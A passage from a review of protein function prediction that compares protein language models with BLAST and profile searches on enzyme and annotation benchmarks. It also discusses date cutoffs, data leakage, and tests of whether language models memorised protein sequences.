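Some of the uncertainty above comes from scoring text. Enzyme classification avoids this because the answer is an EC number, such as 2.7.1.83. The first part gives one of seven broad classes (2 is for enzymes that transfer a chemical group). The second and third narrow down the reaction (2.7.1 enzymes transfer a phosphate to an alcohol group), and the fourth usually identifies the substrate, here pseudouridine. A prediction can match the first one, two or three parts, or all four.

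*Protein Language Models Outperform BLAST for Evolutionarily Distant Enzymes* (2026) compares BLAST with classifiers built on three protein language models, ESM2-650M, ESM2-3B and ProtT5-XL. It combines each language model with nine network designs and tests the classifiers at four levels of the EC number and four identity thresholds, training 1,296 models in total.

On proteins like those in training, simple classifiers predicted all four parts correctly 97.0% of the time. BLAST, searching the same training sequences, came within 0.7 percentage points of that. FAPM and lookup were similarly close on three of the Mol-Instructions tasks.

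On distantly related species, by contrast, the language models beat BLAST. Their lead was up to 31.8 points on proteins from *Giardia lamblia*, a single-celled parasite whose proteins have diverged far from those of well-studied organisms, when BLAST searched a comparable set of 90,000 sequences. On another parasite, *Trichomonas vaginalis*, the lead was up to 26.4 points even though BLAST could search all 520,000 Swiss-Prot sequences. On bacteria and archaea held out from training, the average lead on full EC numbers was 16.9 points.

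These are the largest leads over alignment in this literature, and they can't come from phrasing. They don't depend on elaborate networks either, since the simplest classifiers did best and ESM2-650M was almost as good as a model five times its size. The information that lets these classifiers beat BLAST is already in the embeddings, the vectors that the protein language model produces, before anyone trains it on enzyme functions.

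But accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. BLAST may find no match for a distant protein, while a classifier can always give a best guess. *EC-Bench* (Davoudi, Henry and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of error on 468 enzymes by reporting precision (how many of a method's answers are right), recall (how many of the right answers it finds) and F1, which combines them. These are the scores for full EC numbers.

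| Method | F1, only identical sequences removed | F1, relatives above 30% removed | Precision, only identical sequences removed | Precision, relatives above 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLASTp | 0.502 | 0.431 | 0.612 | 0.527 |
| EnzBert, a protein language model | 0.475 | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.490 |

BLASTp has a slightly higher F1 when close relatives are available and a slightly lower one when they aren't. Only 156 of the test enzymes have a complete EC number, so neither difference means much. BLASTp had the highest precision of any single method on this test set in both conditions, while EnzBert had the highest recall. Davoudi and colleagues therefore recommend homology-based methods for avoiding false positives and language models for finding new enzymes.

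The filter also removed only 879 of 258,386 training sequences, fewer than two per test protein, even though it excluded everything that clustered with a test protein at 30% identity. It is therefore hard to say how distant the remaining relatives were.

Combining several methods gave a higher F1 than any single one, 0.639 before the filter and 0.524 after it. The methods evidently make different mistakes, so at least some of them have learned something the others lack.

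### How embeddings find relatives that alignment misses

BLAST scores a swap of leucine for isoleucine the same everywhere, whether the position is critical to the protein or hardly matters.

A protein language model like ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden residues from the rest of the sequence. This requires learning which residues are plausible at a given position, for example that a position in the protein's interior needs an oily residue. The vector the model computes for a residue therefore reflects its surroundings as well as its letter. Two distant relatives may have different letters at a position but similar vectors, because the position does the same job in both.

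Cohn, Gumaste and colleagues (2026), in *PROTOCOL*, built a search method on this principle. For each residue i of the query, it finds the most similar residue j in the candidate protein and adds up the similarities:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (eᵢ · eⱼ)

where each e is a residue's vector, scaled to length 1. Unlike an alignment, the score ignores the order of the matches. They tested it on SCOPe, a database that classifies protein domains by structure and ancestry. For each query the score is the share of true relatives among the top results, out of the most that could fit there.

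| Search method | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMseqs2 | 85.8% | 61.8% | 34.2% |
| ESM-2 650M, one averaged vector per protein | 87.7% | 66.6% | 51.3% |
| PROTOCOL without training on relatives | 88.3% | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| PROTOCOL, trained | 94.6% | 89.5% | 88.0% |

The gap is smallest for the top result, the only one that lookup uses, which may be why MMseqs2 and ESM-2 lookup scored almost the same on Mol-Instructions. Further down the list, PROTOCOL finds relatives that MMseqs2 mostly misses. A model that can draw on many distant relatives at once has far more information than one that copies the nearest.

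PROTOCOL was trained only on which proteins were related, with no information about function, and none of the test families were in its training data. A system can therefore beat alignment on distant proteins just by being better at finding relatives. This is also the simplest explanation for the results on *Giardia* and *Trichomonas*.

*In the twilight zone of protein sequence homology* found that embeddings from protein language models beat traditional alignment at recognising remote homologs but still perform poorly at very low sequence identity.

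### What a profile search would settle

None of these comparisons gives alignment its best chance. Biologists looking for distant relatives have long searched with the profile of a whole family instead of a single sequence. A profile scores a sequence as

S = Σᵢ log₂ [ pᵢ(aᵢ) / q(aᵢ) ]

where pᵢ(a) is how often residue a occurs at position i in the family and q(a) is how often it occurs in proteins generally. Suppose that 95% of a family's members have glycine at one position, and that glycine makes up 7% of residues overall. A glycine there adds 3.8 bits. At a position where the family has glycine no more often than average, it adds nothing. BLAST's usual scoring table gives a matching glycine about 3 bits in both places.

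HMMER, a standard program for profile searches, adds position-specific probabilities for insertions and deletions. HHblits also turns the query into a profile and compares profiles with profiles. Both programs find distant relatives that pairwise search misses, so they might narrow the gap between BLAST and the language models.

*Sensitive remote homology search by local alignment of small positional embeddings* notes that sequence search works poorly below 20% identity, and that profiles can find more distant relatives but are slow to prepare. Cohn and colleagues also describe profile methods as more sensitive than BLAST, but didn't run one. EC-Bench does include the March 2013 release of PRIAM, which uses enzyme profiles. The other methods had training data from 2017 or 2018, so PRIAM's weak results don't establish whether trained models beat profile methods.

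A fair test would let HHblits build the query's profile from a large collection of unlabelled sequences, then search only the labelled training proteins, because ESM-2 learned from millions of unlabelled sequences, whereas BLAST in these tests had only the labelled set. Unlabelled sequences also contain useful information. *EZpred* (2026), which adds a protein's unlabelled homologs to a deep-learning predictor, reports an F1 of 0.786 for full EC numbers on 720 enzymes, 27% higher than the best existing method. The other methods were not retrained for the comparison, so some of that gain may come from newer data.

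If profile lookup matched Prot2Text-V2 between 40 and 50 bits, the simplest conclusion would be that the model recognises protein families, which is useful but not new. If the model still scored clearly higher, it would have learned something that the family's pattern of conservation doesn't contain, such as a feature that unrelated enzymes share because they bind the same molecule. That still would not prove that the model tracks what individual residues do.

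Until someone runs that test, what these models have learned is better described as a more sensitive search for homologs. That explains the large gains on distant species, the ties on familiar proteins, and the borrowed toxin name. Recognising a family that BLAST misses is an achievement, and for a poorly studied parasite it may be the most useful thing a model can do. But it doesn't show whether a model can predict what a protein does when the protein's family is a poor guide.

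### Biologists check 453 predictions

Biologists most want to annotate the proteins that homology transfer has failed to explain. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested their predictor, DeepECTransformer, on such proteins in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*. They trained its neural network on 22 million enzymes from TrEMBL, the unreviewed part of UniProt, to predict 2,802 EC numbers. When the network makes no prediction, the program uses a homology search instead.

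On about two million held-out enzymes, DeepECTransformer had a precision of 0.971 and a recall of 0.952. The alignment program DIAMOND had a slightly higher precision, 0.981, but a recall of only 0.587, because it made predictions for fewer than two-thirds of the proteins. DeepECTransformer's advantage was therefore its coverage, since its predictions were no more likely to be correct.

Kim and colleagues then ran the program on 1,569 poorly characterised *E. coli* proteins, and it assigned EC numbers to 464 of them. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked 453 of these predictions against databases, published experiments and the neighbouring genes, and sorted them as follows.

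| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than the existing annotation | 27 |
| Correct and new to UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong, with the function of a paralog | 42 |
| Wrong in another way, with published evidence against it | 77 |
| Wrong, with the same EC number repeated across many proteins | 126 |

Most of the correct answers were already known. UniProt had the identical EC number in 121 cases, and 87% of those were already in the version that the training data came from. Excluding the 163 predictions that repeated existing annotations or made them less specific, 290 remain, of which three (about 1%) were correct.

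This count may be a little harsh. A correct prediction about an unstudied protein could only be rated uncertain, because no published evidence would exist to confirm it. The auditors also say that "most" of the repeated EC numbers were errors, so a few may have been correct. But published evidence directly contradicts 119 of the 290 predictions and confirms only three.

DeepECTransformer's annotation of the protein YeiI is a typical paralog error. UniProt lists YeiI as a sugar kinase with an unknown substrate, EC 2.7.1.-, and DeepECTransformer predicted 2.7.1.83, pseudouridine kinase. But *E. coli* already has a pseudouridine kinase, PsuK, and mutants without it can't grow on pseudouridine as their carbon source. If YeiI did the same job, these mutants should still grow, unless they weren't making YeiI at the time. The first three parts of the predicted number agree with UniProt and only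 the substrate is wrong, as one would expect from a model that recognises a protein family but can't distinguish its members.

Kim and colleagues also tested three of their predictions in a test tube, and all three proteins showed the predicted activity. The auditors accept only one, YgfF. They reject YciO, whose activity is thousands of times weaker than that of the enzyme it resembles. The third, YjdM, can break down phosphonoacetate, but in most species its gene isn't near the genes for handling such compounds, so they rate it uncertain.

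An existing profile-based classification also assigns YgfF the activity that DeepECTransformer predicted. A profile search could therefore have produced the only laboratory-tested prediction that the auditors fully accept.

In their original paper, Kim and colleagues describe the program's predictions as candidates for further review that need experimental confirmation. They also report that UniProt listed the algal protein P93052 as a lactate dehydrogenase, but the program predicted that it was a malate dehydrogenase, and an experiment confirmed the prediction. The program could not have got this result by copying the UniProt label. However, a search that used the protein's relatives instead of its own record might have caught the same error, so the result is stronger evidence that the program is useful than that it has a new kind of knowledge.

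### Why accuracy on known enzymes did not carry over

The held-out test contained only enzymes whose EC numbers the program could name. Many uncharacterised proteins aren't enzymes at all, and others may catalyse reactions that have no EC number yet. Let π be the share of proteins with a function the program can name, r the share of those that it labels correctly, and f the share of the other proteins that it labels anyway. If one ignores wrong labels on the first group, then

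precision = π · r / (π · r + (1 − π) · f)

In the held-out test π is 1, so f has no effect on the result. Suppose that among the uncharacterised proteins π is 5%, r is 90% and f is 27%. The program would then label about 30% of them, close to the 464 out of 1,569 it actually labelled, and only 15% of its hypothetical labels would be right. These values are invented, but they show how a program can be very accurate on known enzymes and mostly wrong on unknown proteins without getting any worse at recognising enzymes.

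The audit contains clear cases of this. DeepECTransformer labelled EutK, part of the shell of a bacterial compartment, as an enzyme that modifies transfer RNA. It assigned another RNA-modifying function to PerR, a protein that regulates genes.

Predictors also do much worse on some sets made up entirely of enzymes, so non-enzymes can't be the whole explanation. EC-Bench includes Price-149, a set of 149 bacterial proteins with experimentally supported functions. Homology-based methods are known to struggle on this set. DeepECTransformer had the best F1 for full EC numbers, 0.427, but Davoudi and colleagues warn that its training data may have included some of the answers.

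Part of the difference probably comes from the labels. Most labels in a held-out test come from homology transfer, as they do on the text benchmarks, while those in Price-149 have experimental support. How the proteins were selected also matters. A protein usually remains uncharacterised because its relatives are distant, uncharacterised themselves, or known to do several different things, whereas the held-out enzymes are mostly easy cases that annotation pipelines have already handled.

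The auditors also used evidence that isn't in the protein's sequence, such as which other genes the organism has and what happens when one of them is missing. Even a well-trained predictor can't make these checks if it receives only one sequence, but it could decline to answer more often. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues want predictors to report how uncertain each answer is, and a test that included non-enzymes and unfamiliar reactions would show whether those estimates are reliable.

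## Tests built from newly recorded proteins

Most of DeepECTransformer's correct answers about poorly characterised *E. coli* proteins were already in UniProt. A date-based test tries to prevent this by scoring a model only on proteins or annotations that entered the databases after the model's training ended, so it can't have memorised the entry that contains the answer.

### Locked predictions in the CAFA contests

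Biologists used this kind of test long before anyone tested language models on proteins. *A large-scale evaluation of computational protein function prediction* (Radivojac, Clark and colleagues, 2013) describes the first contest of this kind, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA). The organisers released 48,298 proteins that had no experimentally confirmed function, and 30 teams had four months, until January 2011, to predict Gene Ontology terms for them. The organisers then waited 11 months for new experimental annotations to accumulate and scored 54 methods on the 866 proteins that had received some.

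Nobody could have trained on those annotations, because the databases didn't contain them when the predictions were locked. Tests of language models are usually weaker in this respect because they use existing entries, so the tester has to rely on what is known about when each model's training ended.

Each CAFA prediction came with a confidence score. For every threshold t, the organisers computed the precision P(t) and recall R(t) of the terms above it, and reported the best balance of the two:

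Fmax = max over t of 2 · P(t) · R(t) / (P(t) + R(t))

One baseline used BLAST to transfer terms from experimentally annotated Swiss-Prot proteins, with sequence identity as the confidence score. Another, called Naive, gave every protein the same terms, ranked by how common they are. BLAST scored 0.38 on molecular function, where 33 models beat it, and 0.26 on biological process, where 26 models did. The profile method PSI-BLAST did no better, at 0.38 and 0.24. Radivojac and colleagues believe PSI-BLAST found more remote homologs but lost the benefit by reordering the close ones.

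Although all the annotations were new, many of the proteins had well-studied relatives. Of the 531 proteins scored on molecular function, 188 (35%) were at least 60% identical to a protein with an experimental annotation. BLAST beat Naive on these and did about as well as Naive on the rest.

*Homology-based inference sets the bar high for protein function prediction* (Hamp, Kassner and colleagues, 2013) showed that BLAST's poor result was weak evidence about homology transfer in general. For a course exercise in Munich, three groups of students had each worked from the same description to write a program that found a protein's relatives with PSI-BLAST and transferred the relatives' terms to it. After the contest, Hamp and colleagues tuned the programs and combined them into one, MetaStudent′, using only data from before the deadline. The table gives Fmax on an earlier, smaller set of CAFA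 proteins, so BLAST's scores differ from those above.

| Method | Molecular function | Biological process |
|---|---|---|
| Best contest entry | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| MetaStudent′ (tuned after the contest) | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Student program A | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Student program C | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Student program B | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Common terms for every protein | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| BLAST baseline | 0.34 | 0.21 |

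Program B had a bug that swapped two columns in a table of how terms relate. With the bug fixed and its settings tuned, it scored 0.45 and 0.36. The choice between copying only experimental annotations and copying all of them was also important.

BLAST lost to a method that ignores the protein. Gillis and Pavlidis (2013), in *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment*, traced this result to the scoring. Under an early version of the contest's rules, answering "molecular function" for every protein, which is always true but uninformative, scored 0.19. They also measured how well each method ranked proteins that have a given function above those that lack it, where 0.5 is random. On biological process, BLAST scored 0.75, the best of the individual methods they had data for, compared with an average of 0.63.

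These results predate protein language models, and *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods shows an improvement* reports that the top methods were already better by the second contest, three years later. But a date-based test still needs a carefully built homology baseline, because a careless one can make almost any method look good.

### LiveProteinBench: 12 tasks on entries from 2025

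*LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a date cutoff to test language models. Its 1,797 questions concern proteins with experimentally supported annotations that UniProt first released after 1 January 2025. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Some models also received images of the protein's structure, but these made little difference to GPT-5's score, which was 60.7% with them and 60.5% without.

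The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5, the best open general model (Qwen3-32B) and the three specialised models.

| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | BioMedGPT-R1 | EvoLlama | Evolla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic activity | 200 | 79.5 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| EC number | 200 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 17.0 |
| Molecular function | 195 | 75.9 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 22.1 | 24.1 |
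| Biological process | 193 | 68.9 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| Pathway | 200 | 30.5 | 13.0 | 29.0 | 14.5 | 21.0 |
| Active site | 146 | 84.9 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 24.7 | 30.8 |
| Cofactor | 186 | 57.5 | 34.4 | 32.3 | 29.6 | 23.1 |
| Motif position | 52 | 61.5 | 38.5 | 11.5 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| Transmembrane | 134 | 75.4 | 68.7 | 26.9 | 20.1 | 24.6 |
| Cellular component | 196 | 74.0 | 55.6 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 15.3 |
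| Optimal pH | 54 | 46.3 | 37.0 | 22.2 | 27.8 | 25.9 |
| Thermal adaptation | 41 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 22.0 | 26.8 |
| All questions | 1,797 | 60.7 | 40.2 | 31.8 | 24.3 | 23.0 |

GPT-5 leads the open and specialised models by over 20 points. Rong and colleagues report this lead for proprietary general models as a group, but o3 leads Qwen3-32B by only 16 points, and GPT-4o, at 36.5%, scored below four open models. Newer models have overtaken all of these. No specialised model scored above 32%, and two of the three did no better than guessing.

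GPT-5's 84.9% on active sites is perhaps its most interesting score, because the model has to pick out particular residues in the given sequence and can't simply copy their positions from a relative's record, where the numbering may differ. It could still find the residues from a conserved motif. Rong and colleagues suspect that models do this, because those that score well on motifs also tend to score well on active sites.

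The EC scores are hard to believe. An EC number is a code for a reaction, yet GPT-5 picks the right reaction 79.5% of the time and the right EC number only 24.0% of the time. The average EC score across all 17 models is 24.6%, almost exactly what guessing would give. An error in the answer key would explain these scores better than the possibility that some codes are too new for the models to know. In one EC question that Rong and colleagues print, the four options span three of the seven main classes, so knowing the general type of reaction should help even if the code is new.

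The pathway task also looks suspicious. DeepSeek-R1 scores 8.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16.0%, both far below chance, so these models must consistently pick a wrong option. Someone should check the answer keys for both tasks before drawing conclusions from the scores.

Invalid replies also affect the comparison. Rong and colleagues asked models for reasoning followed by a letter, and measured how often they complied. GPT-5 did so at least 96% of the time on every task, while BioMedGPT-R1 and Evolla never did. These two still have accuracy scores, so the scoring must have accepted some answers in other formats, but the paper doesn't explain how.

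With a solved example in the prompt, EvoLlama followed the answer format close to 100% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 24.3% to 30.0%. Formatting therefore explains some of its gap to GPT-5, but about 30 points remain. Evolla kept breaking the format even with an example, so its score may be a poor measure of its knowledge of proteins.

Rong and colleagues describe only a date filter. They don't remove proteins that resemble older ones, and they report no alignment baseline. This is a serious omission because lookup matched or beat fine-tuned models on older benchmarks. A simple baseline would search Swiss-Prot as it stood in December 2024 and choose the option closest to the top hit's annotation. Without one, it is unclear whether even GPT-5 does better than lookup on these questions.

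### One new entry and its history

One of the benchmark's sample questions shows that selecting proteins by date may exclude little. It gives a sequence of 194 residues and asks which of four reactions the protein catalyses. The correct answer is the reaction catalysed by peptidyl-tRNA hydrolase, an enzyme that frees transfer RNA from an attached peptide.

The sample answer identifies the family from a conserved motif around the residues HGGH. It then rules out the other options, for example because one of those enzymes would have about 540 residues and bind an iron-sulphur cluster. It also wrongly gives the protein's length as 170 residues, but this makes no difference because the options come from such different families that recognising the family is enough.

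Peptidyl-tRNA hydrolases occur throughout bacteria, and biologists solved the structure of the *E. coli* version in the 1990s. A model trained before 2025 could have learned the motif from any of these relatives. The date cutoff excludes this protein's own entry but none of its relatives' entries, so it does not prevent homology transfer.

The sequence may be old too. Laboratories deposit whole genomes, and the predicted proteins go into TrEMBL, often with a family name from annotation software. A curator may review one of them only years later. UniProt keeps the accession number when that happens, so the number sometimes indicates when the sequence was first added. Another protein in the benchmark has the accession Q8U3G4, from a range that UniProt assigned around 2002, so its sequence has almost certainly been public for more than twenty years.

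The experiment may also have been public before the entry, since curators normally work from published papers. Rong and colleagues compared entry dates with publication dates. This should exclude many older findings, but they don't mention preprints, which can appear many months before the paper. Gillis and Pavlidis found a similar problem in CAFA, where many of the most informative predictions recovered known sequence similarity or were "post-dictions", meaning that the literature already documented the function.

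A date cutoff therefore rules out recall of the new entry, provided that the model's training ended before the entry appeared. The model could still recall an earlier record or paper, infer the answer from a homologous protein, or recognise the protein's family. Models trained later may have seen the 2025 entries, so Rong and colleagues built a system that keeps adding new ones. A more recent test of general-purpose models uses structures released in August 2026.

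Family recognition alone could produce high scores on new entries. If a model recognises a share f of the proteins well enough to answer correctly, and guesses among four options for the rest, its accuracy is

A = f + (1 − f) / 4, so f = (A − 0.25) / 0.75

GPT-5's 79.5% on catalytic activity corresponds to f = 0.73. A model that identified the families of 73% of the proteins and guessed on the rest would get the same score.

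### Why scores fall on newer entries

Rong and colleagues also tested five models on entries from 2020, using the five tasks where models had done worst. All five models scored lower on the 2025 entries. GPT-5 fell from 66.8% to 38.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 65.0% to 36.4% and DeepSeek-V3 from 50.1% to 35.3%. Rong and colleagues take this as evidence that the new benchmark measures reasoning instead of memory.

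Memorisation of the older entries would produce such a drop, but so would other differences between the two sets. Proteins first characterised in 2025 may have more distant relatives or more unusual functions than the older ones. Choosing the tasks with the lowest scores also biases the comparison. If a task has low scores because of a faulty answer key, the 2020 version will look much easier, and the difference will look like memorisation. The EC task accounts for 83 of the 178 additional questions that GPT-5 got right on the 2020 set.

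A better comparison would use all 12 tasks and match each 2025 protein with a 2020 protein that is about as similar to its own closest annotated relative. If the drop persisted, memorisation would be a much more likely explanation.

### SeqStudio: new entries with and without tools

SeqStudio, described in *Generative reasoning emulating expert curation moves protein functional annotation beyond pattern matching*, gives the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 the results of a BLAST search of Swiss-Prot and the output of other bioinformatics programs. InterProScan matches the protein to known domains and families, Foldseek finds similar structures, and TMHMM predicts which segments cross a membrane. The model then writes a summary and fills in six fields, including the protein's family and its location in the cell.

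SeqStudio's developers tested it on 1,057 Swiss-Prot entries created in 2025. It named the family correctly in 84.6% of cases and the location in 91.9%. GPT-5, given only the sequence, got the family right in 24.1% of cases. A language model graded the answers and counted incomplete ones as correct if they contained no errors.

GPT-5's score of 24.1% is far below its scores on most of LiveProteinBench's function tasks. The proteins and questions differ, but the format probably matters a great deal. Given four options, a model can check the sequence for the features of each family listed, as the sample answer about peptidyl-tRNA hydrolase does, whereas without options it has to come up with the family itself.

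Rong and colleagues call their benchmark "contamination-free", but SeqStudio's developers acknowledge that entry dates don't rule out memorisation. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in late 2025, so some entries may predate the end of its training.

The gap between 84.6% and 24.1% shows how much the tools help, but not what the language model adds to them. In a separate test on 10,000 older entries, DeepSeek-V3.2 named the family in 8.7% of cases without tools, 93.0% with InterProScan alone and 93.2% with all the tools. InterProScan is designed to place a new protein in a known family, so for this question the language model may have done little more than report its result.

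SeqStudio's 98.2% on structural class is even less informative, because the reference answers come partly from Pfam, a database of protein families that InterProScan searches. Combining evidence may help more on enzymes, where the score on the older entries rose from 73.6% with InterProScan alone to 80.3% with all the tools.

On the same older entries, BLAST alone brought the family score to only 31.0%. SeqStudio uses the BLAST hits to collect Gene Ontology terms, which describe functions and locations, not families. A lookup baseline that copied the family from the top hit's record would probably do much better. As with the student programs at CAFA, implementation details can make homology transfer look less effective than it is.

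Tools may also help a model use what it has memorised. In a small test, the language model misidentified the gene-editing protein Cas9 as a kinase when given only its sequence. With the tools, it described how Cas9 recognises and cuts DNA, including steps that InterProScan's output didn't mention. Its training data probably covered Cas9 many times, but it needed a clue to the protein's identity to use that knowledge. The same could happen with a new protein from a well-studied family, however recent its entry.

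SeqStudio's family score is around 90% on Swiss-Prot as a whole and about five points lower on the 2025 entries. The difference is hard to interpret because the two runs used different evidence. On the 2025 entries, the developers ran the tools to get domain and Gene Ontology annotations. For large-scale runs, they saved time by taking these annotations from the proteins' own UniProt records, which may have raised the score on older proteins.

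SeqStudio's developers say they excluded each protein from its own search results, but they describe no step to exclude close relatives or other entries from 2025. The organisers of the second CAFA contest built their BLAST baseline only from annotations available at the cutoff date. A similar rule for SeqStudio would limit its searches to databases from December 2024. Running InterProScan and a plain BLAST lookup on the same 1,057 proteins, without a language model, would then show how much of the 84.6% depends on DeepSeek-V3.2.

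## What pretraining has already shown the model

A date cutoff limits which database entries a model could have trained on, and a cluster split limits which proteins appear in its fine-tuning data, but neither controls the earlier pretraining. Fei and colleagues kept the test proteins of Prot2Text-V2 below 40% identity to its fine-tuning data. But the model's encoder, ESM-2, had already trained on tens of millions of UniProt sequences, almost certainly including many of the test proteins or their close relatives. Its text model, Llama-3.1-8B, had trained on a large part of the public web.

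### Sequence, annotation, or both together

Pretraining can expose a model to a test protein's sequence, its annotation, or both together. A protein language model may have trained on the 150 letters of A4WLK4, the lumazine synthase from the first section, with no text attached. It would then learn which residues tend to occur together in the family, but not the words "lumazine synthase". A text model may have trained on a description of the protein without the sequence. It can use this only once something identifies the protein, as the tools did when SeqStudio's language model failed to recognise Cas9. Or a model may have trained on the whole database record, with the sequence and annotation together, and record recall is possible only in this case.

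In a system like Prot2Text-V2, the encoder may have been pretrained on a protein's sequence and the text model on its description. Neither component was pretrained on the two together, so the system still has to learn the connection from other proteins during fine-tuning.

Whether pretraining on a test protein's sequence alone is unfair depends on the intended use. Someone who wants to annotate the millions of unreviewed proteins in TrEMBL can first train an encoder on all their sequences, so a test on sequences the encoder has already seen is realistic. The same test would overestimate performance on proteins from a newly sequenced organism.

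In 2020, *UDSMProt* measured a simple version of the effect by comparing two protein classifiers. One used profiles built from all of Swiss-Prot, including the test proteins, and the other used profiles built only from the training clusters. The first always did slightly better. *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining* (Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2024) raised the same concern about protein language models, whose reported performance may not hold for proteins very unlike those in the pretraining data.

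If the pretraining data are public, researchers can remove similar proteins from the test set. *Learning protein representations with conformational dynamics* removed every test protein that was at least 30% identical to a sequence in the pretraining data of one model component. The same filter would hardly work for ESM-2, because its pretraining data cover so much of UniProt that few natural proteins would remain in the test set.

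### Retraining the encoder without the test proteins

The alternative is to keep the test set and pretrain a new encoder. Szymborski and Emad (2026) did this in *A flaw in using pretrained protein language models in protein protein interaction*, for models that use the sequences of two proteins to predict whether they bind to each other.

Protein interaction prediction already had a history of inflated scores. Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, found that with random splits, models learned only from sequence similarity and from how many partners each protein had in the data. A model can do well on such a split by predicting an interaction for any protein with many known partners. *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* suggests another shortcut in data from several species. Real partners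 come from the same species, but randomly paired proteins often don't, so a network may only need to detect how distantly related the species are.

Researchers responded with stricter splits that keep similar proteins from appearing in both the training and test sets. But an encoder pretrained on all of UniProt has already been trained on the proteins that the split holds out. To measure the effect, Szymborski and Emad pretrained small protein language models on two datasets, a "strict" one that controlled for this overlap and a "non-strict" one that didn't. Pretraining on the non-strict data measurably inflated the interaction scores.

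They also tested predicting database keywords for single proteins, and the inflation did not necessarily appear there. This result matters more for protein-text benchmarks than the main one, because assigning keywords is close to the task in those benchmarks. Together with the small effect in *UDSMProt*, it suggests that exposure to sequences without their annotations does little to inflate annotation scores. The evidence is limited, though. Larger models generally memorise more, so it may not apply to Prot2Text-V2, whose encoder has three billion parameters.

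It is unclear why pairs are more vulnerable. One possibility is that familiar sequences tend to belong to well-studied families, whose members have more recorded partners, so an encoder's familiarity with a protein becomes a clue to the answer. Models with and without pretrained encoders failed to generalise to interactions between human and SARS-CoV-2 proteins or to the effect of single mutations on binding strength.

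*Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau at an accuracy* attributes the gains on interaction data with reduced leakage to ESM-2's vectors, with accuracy levelling off at 0.65. Part of these modest gains could come from test proteins that were already in ESM-2's pretraining data.

### Near-identical structures with different sequences

Excluding sequences similar to the test proteins from pretraining would still leave proteins with similar shapes. *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of two phosphorylases, each a complex of five identical chains. Their sequences are only 26.5% identical, which is in the twilight zone, but the surfaces where their chains meet have nearly the same structure and amino acids.

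To find out how common this is, the researchers drew five samples of about 50,000 interactions from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of protein structures. They split each sample 90:10 into training and test sets, using several rules. A program called iDist converted every contact surface into a vector and counted two surfaces as near-duplicates if their vectors were close enough. It found 97% of the near-duplicates that a slower structural alignment finds, and 99% of its matches were correct.

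| Rule for dividing the data | Test interactions with a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|
| Individual interactions at random | 86% |
| Whole PDB entries at random | 65% |
| Most recent PDB entries in the test set | 61% |
| Clusters at 30% sequence identity, fast method (Linclust) | 37% |
| Clusters at 30% sequence identity, standard MMseqs2 | 30% |

The split by date was little better than the random split of PDB entries at separating near-duplicates, which is another reason not to equate a new entry with a new protein. The cluster splits did much better but still left near-duplicates for about a third of the test interactions. They were stricter in one respect than the split behind Prot-Inst-OOD, because they kept any proteins connected through a chain of shared clusters or interactions on the same side of the split.

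These percentages don't show how much near-duplicates raise a model's score, and a contact surface is only one part of a protein. But proteins that share a structure often have a distant common ancestor, and protein language models can find distant relatives that alignment misses. So even after a split with MMseqs2, the training data can still contain relatives of the test proteins that ESM-2 recognises. The program that checks a split should be at least as sensitive to such relatives as the model being tested. For single proteins, Foldseek, which searches by structure, would be a reasonable choice.

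Knowledge of a dataset can help separate training and test data better than any general program. On SKEMPI, a collection of mutated protein complexes, splitting by individual interaction left 56% of the test interactions with near-duplicates in the training set. Splitting by the biological groups that SKEMPI's creators had published reduced this to zero. For pretrained models, whose training data are usually fixed, *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* recommends measuring and reporting the overlap with the test data.

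### Predicting the next amino acid

Researchers outside the company can't measure this overlap for a closed commercial model, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Tu and Chen (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginning of a protein, asked for the next ten amino acids, and scored only the first. They then repeated the test with a shuffled copy of the same protein, which has the same amino acids in a different order. A model that only knows which amino acids are common should do equally well on both.

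Famous proteins are unsuitable for this test. Many papers print the sequence of green fluorescent protein, for instance, and most leading models can recite it. Tu and Chen instead used 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins from 167 families of unknown function. None of the families has a solved structure or more than three papers about it, and none of the proteins has a relative in UniProt at 90% identity or more. They cut each sequence at five points, which gave 3,340 questions on real sequences and the same number on shuffled ones.

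Claude Fable 5.2 named the next amino acid correctly 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.9% and 7.5%. The table compares the gap between real and shuffled proteins for some of the models, including four protein language models that received the same input.

| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
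| ProGen3-3B | Protein | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 14.9 |
| ProtGPT2 | Protein | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General | 8.9 |
| ESM-2 650M | Protein | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 0.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 0.9 |

ESM-2 scored low partly because the format kept it from using the residues on both sides of a gap, as it normally does. When it could use both sides, its advantage on real sequences rose to 34.6 points.

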